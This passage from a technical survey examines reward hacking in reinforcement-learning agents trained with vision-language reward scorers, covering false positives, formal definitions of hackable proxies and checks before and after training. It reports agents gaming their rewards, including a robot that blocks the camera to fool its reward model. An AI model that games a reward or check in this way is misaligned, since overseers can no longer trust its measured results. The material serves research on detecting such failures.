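where $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity score, $\hat q$ is the threshold and $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the score passed it. An instruction that appeared to succeed at 30% of steps pays 0.7 instead of 1.

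The researchers set the threshold so that about 90% of correctly matched examples pass. This limits missed successes but doesn't limit how many failures also pass.

The table shows results for the version that scores single frames. Each figure is a type of geometric mean of the success rates on the individual instructions, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Reward in addition to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
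|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| CLIP and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| CLIP with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The plain CLIP reward was worse than no extra reward in all three games. BiMI tripled the MiniGrid result, and Huang and colleagues report large gains over plain CLIP. But adding CLIP and BiMI to the novelty bonus clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, made almost no difference in MiniGrid, and hurt performance in Crafter.

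In the survival game Crafter, a fixed list of instructions can't tell the agent what to do when a zombie attacks, and BiMI reduces the reward for things the agent has to do repeatedly, such as drinking water. These problems may matter more in Crafter than false positives do.

Huang and colleagues also warn against trusting a scorer's accuracy on test data. One of their Crafter models had a precision of 0.98, so only 2% of the test pairs it accepted were wrong, yet agents trained with it still did badly. Precision on test pairs is weak evidence of how a scorer will perform on the scenes an agent seeks out. The 0.98 figure is also doubtful, because together with the reported recall of 0.97 it would give an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.98, but the paper reports 0.85. An F1 score of 0.85 would fit a precision of about 0.76, unless the researchers averaged the figures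 over separate groups.

Earlier results seem to conflict with these. Bahdanau and colleagues thought that false positives had helped their agents at first, and Du and colleagues' agents were fairly robust to them. But Bahdanau and colleagues kept retraining their classifier on states the agent visited, so it could correct its mistakes, whereas Huang and colleagues' scorers stayed fixed. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks with very rare rewards, and acknowledge that this may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

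The 2026 test in *VLAW* shows that false positives are still a problem for generative judges. But too much caution can be just as damaging, as Parac and Ardon found when their system overestimated its detector's error rate. The threshold therefore has to fit the detector's actual error rates.

### The theory of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is possible to improve a policy by the reward used in training, called the proxy, and make it worse by the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

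$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed amount for each.

| True value (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
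| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

So a designer can sometimes leave out a goal or get the weights wrong without causing a reversal. But this depends on the robot either always or never cleaning a given room. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the first proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

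Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the agent to policies that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't help. Both results hold because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If two rewards weight these visits in ways that produce different rankings, some small change in the visits raises one return and lowers the other.

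Skalse and colleagues claim that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this claim requires an extra condition, which fails only when the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line.

The main theorem covers whether a reversal exists, not how much harm it does. If every score is within $\eta$ of the true level, the minimum and any weighted average are also within $\eta$ of their true values, while a product of $n$ scores is within $n\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.05 and the reward is the minimum, the policy with the highest average reward has a true average at most 0.1 below the best possible, because the error can lower the best policy's average by 0.05 and raise another's by 0.05. An average reward of 0.95 guarantees a true average of at least 0.90. Small errors therefore do limited harm even when the rewards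 are hackable. A false positive is an error of nearly 1, so this limit doesn't help with detectors that sometimes fail completely.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that takes the size of the harm into account. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic example, average speed correlates with shorter commutes under human driving, but a policy trained to raise average speed does worse than human drivers on the true reward.

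A high correlation between the score and the truth under the base policy offers little protection. Suppose the base policy spends half its time in kitchens that meet both goals, and the detector is wrong in only one scene, where the policy spends 0.1% of its time. The correlation is then 0.998. An agent that reaches this scene quickly and stays there earns almost the maximum reward but never meets the goals.

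*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) claims to prove that its repaired reward is not hackable in this weaker sense. With such a guarantee, the agent does at least as well as the base policy on the true reward as a whole. If that reward is a sum of several goals, the agent may still do worse on one of them.

Even with perfect scores, an agent may learn the wrong behaviour if it trains in a simulation with inaccurate physics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for this case. If the agent has a sufficiently wide choice of policies, then for any two models of the environment, either the policies rank in the same order under both, every policy has the same return under at least one, or some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders. A designer who trains a robot in simulation therefore has to check the result on the real robot.

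### Checks before training

A designer can test the scores on a set of labelled scenes before training an agent. One measure is EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021 and which Rocamonde and colleagues used to compare CLIP's scores with human labels. It is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards after a correction that removes shaping bonuses of the kind Goyal and colleagues used. For rewards that depend only on the new state, the correction just subtracts a constant, so $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between scores and labels. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect disagreement.

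With yes-or-no labels, the correlation is

$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{\bar c_1 - \bar c_0}{\sigma},$$

where $p$ is the share of scenes that meet the goal, $\bar c_1$ and $\bar c_0$ are the average scores of scenes that do and don't meet it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose successes average 0.30 and failures 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. If half the scenes are successes, the distance is 0.38. If only 1% are, it is 0.63, although the scorer is the same. EPIC distances are therefore comparable only when they come from similar sets of scenes.

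A reward can also have a serious fault despite a low EPIC distance. The detector with one faulty scene has a distance of only 0.03 on the scenes that the base policy visits. The designer should compare the combined reward with people's overall judgements as well as measuring each goal separately, because EPIC distance ignores the differences in scale that can let one goal dominate a sum.

Another option is to rank whole episodes once by inferred return and once by true return, then compare the two rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Computing it requires the true return, which a designer usually has only on benchmarks. Rahman and Wachs propose using τ to tell reliable prompts from misleading ones, but in their results, prompts that describe the opposite of the goal do about as well as the intended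 ones.

| Task and source of episodes | τ for the intended prompt | τ for the opposite prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, random actions | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| Inverted pendulum, random actions | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| Two-legged robot, random actions | 0.337 | 0.351 |
| Two-legged robot, partly trained agents | 0.859 | 0.876 |
| Four-legged robot, random actions | −0.388 | −0.459 |
| Four-legged robot, partly trained agents | 0.587 | 0.595 |

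Rahman and Wachs read the CartPole figures as a sign that the right order is easy to achieve in simple tasks. The effect of episode length described earlier is a more likely explanation, though they didn't test it. If CLIP scored every frame 0.25, a 200-step episode would total 50 and a 100-step one would total 25, so the ranking would be right even though the score contained no information about the pole.

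Comparing average scores per step, or using episodes of equal length, would remove this effect. The opposite prompt is also a useful control. If its τ is similar to that of the intended prompt, the agreement doesn't come from the meaning of the words.

The paper also claims that τ strongly predicts how well agents learn. Its evidence is three CartPole prompts with nearly the same meaning. Their τ values differ by 0.003, and the agents trained with them took between 27,000 and 29,000 steps to solve the task.

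### Checks after training

Even a good set of test scenes may not include the ones a trained agent learns to reach, so the designer also has to check the agent's behaviour. The most informative check is to have people watch episodes and rate each goal separately, without seeing the scores, because a single overall rating would reveal a problem without showing which goal it came from. If the combined reward is 0.95 but raters find the mug on the shelf in 95% of episodes and the drawer closed in only 40%, the drawer's detector is probably at fault.

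Rocamonde and colleagues relied on a single rater from their own team and describe their procedure as very basic and possibly biased. They recommend independent monitoring of agents trained on automated feedback. For a multi-goal agent, a better test would use several raters who don't know which method produced each video.

The raters may also need a different view from the scorer's. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. A person watching through the same camera could be fooled too.

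A single check at the end of training may come too late. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In another study they cite, training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Rating episodes at several points during training lets the designer return to a version from before the collapse.

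If raters see no failures on a goal in 20 randomly chosen episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With 100 episodes, the limit falls to 3%. Random episodes give a fair estimate of the failure rate, but the designer should also look at the episodes with the highest rewards, where the policy is most likely to have exploited errors in the scores. Asking raters whether anything else looks wrong can catch problems that no written goal covers, such as a robot walking backwards.

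Finally, the raters' results need to stay linked to individual episodes, because a separate success rate for each goal doesn't show how often the agent met all the goals in the same episode.
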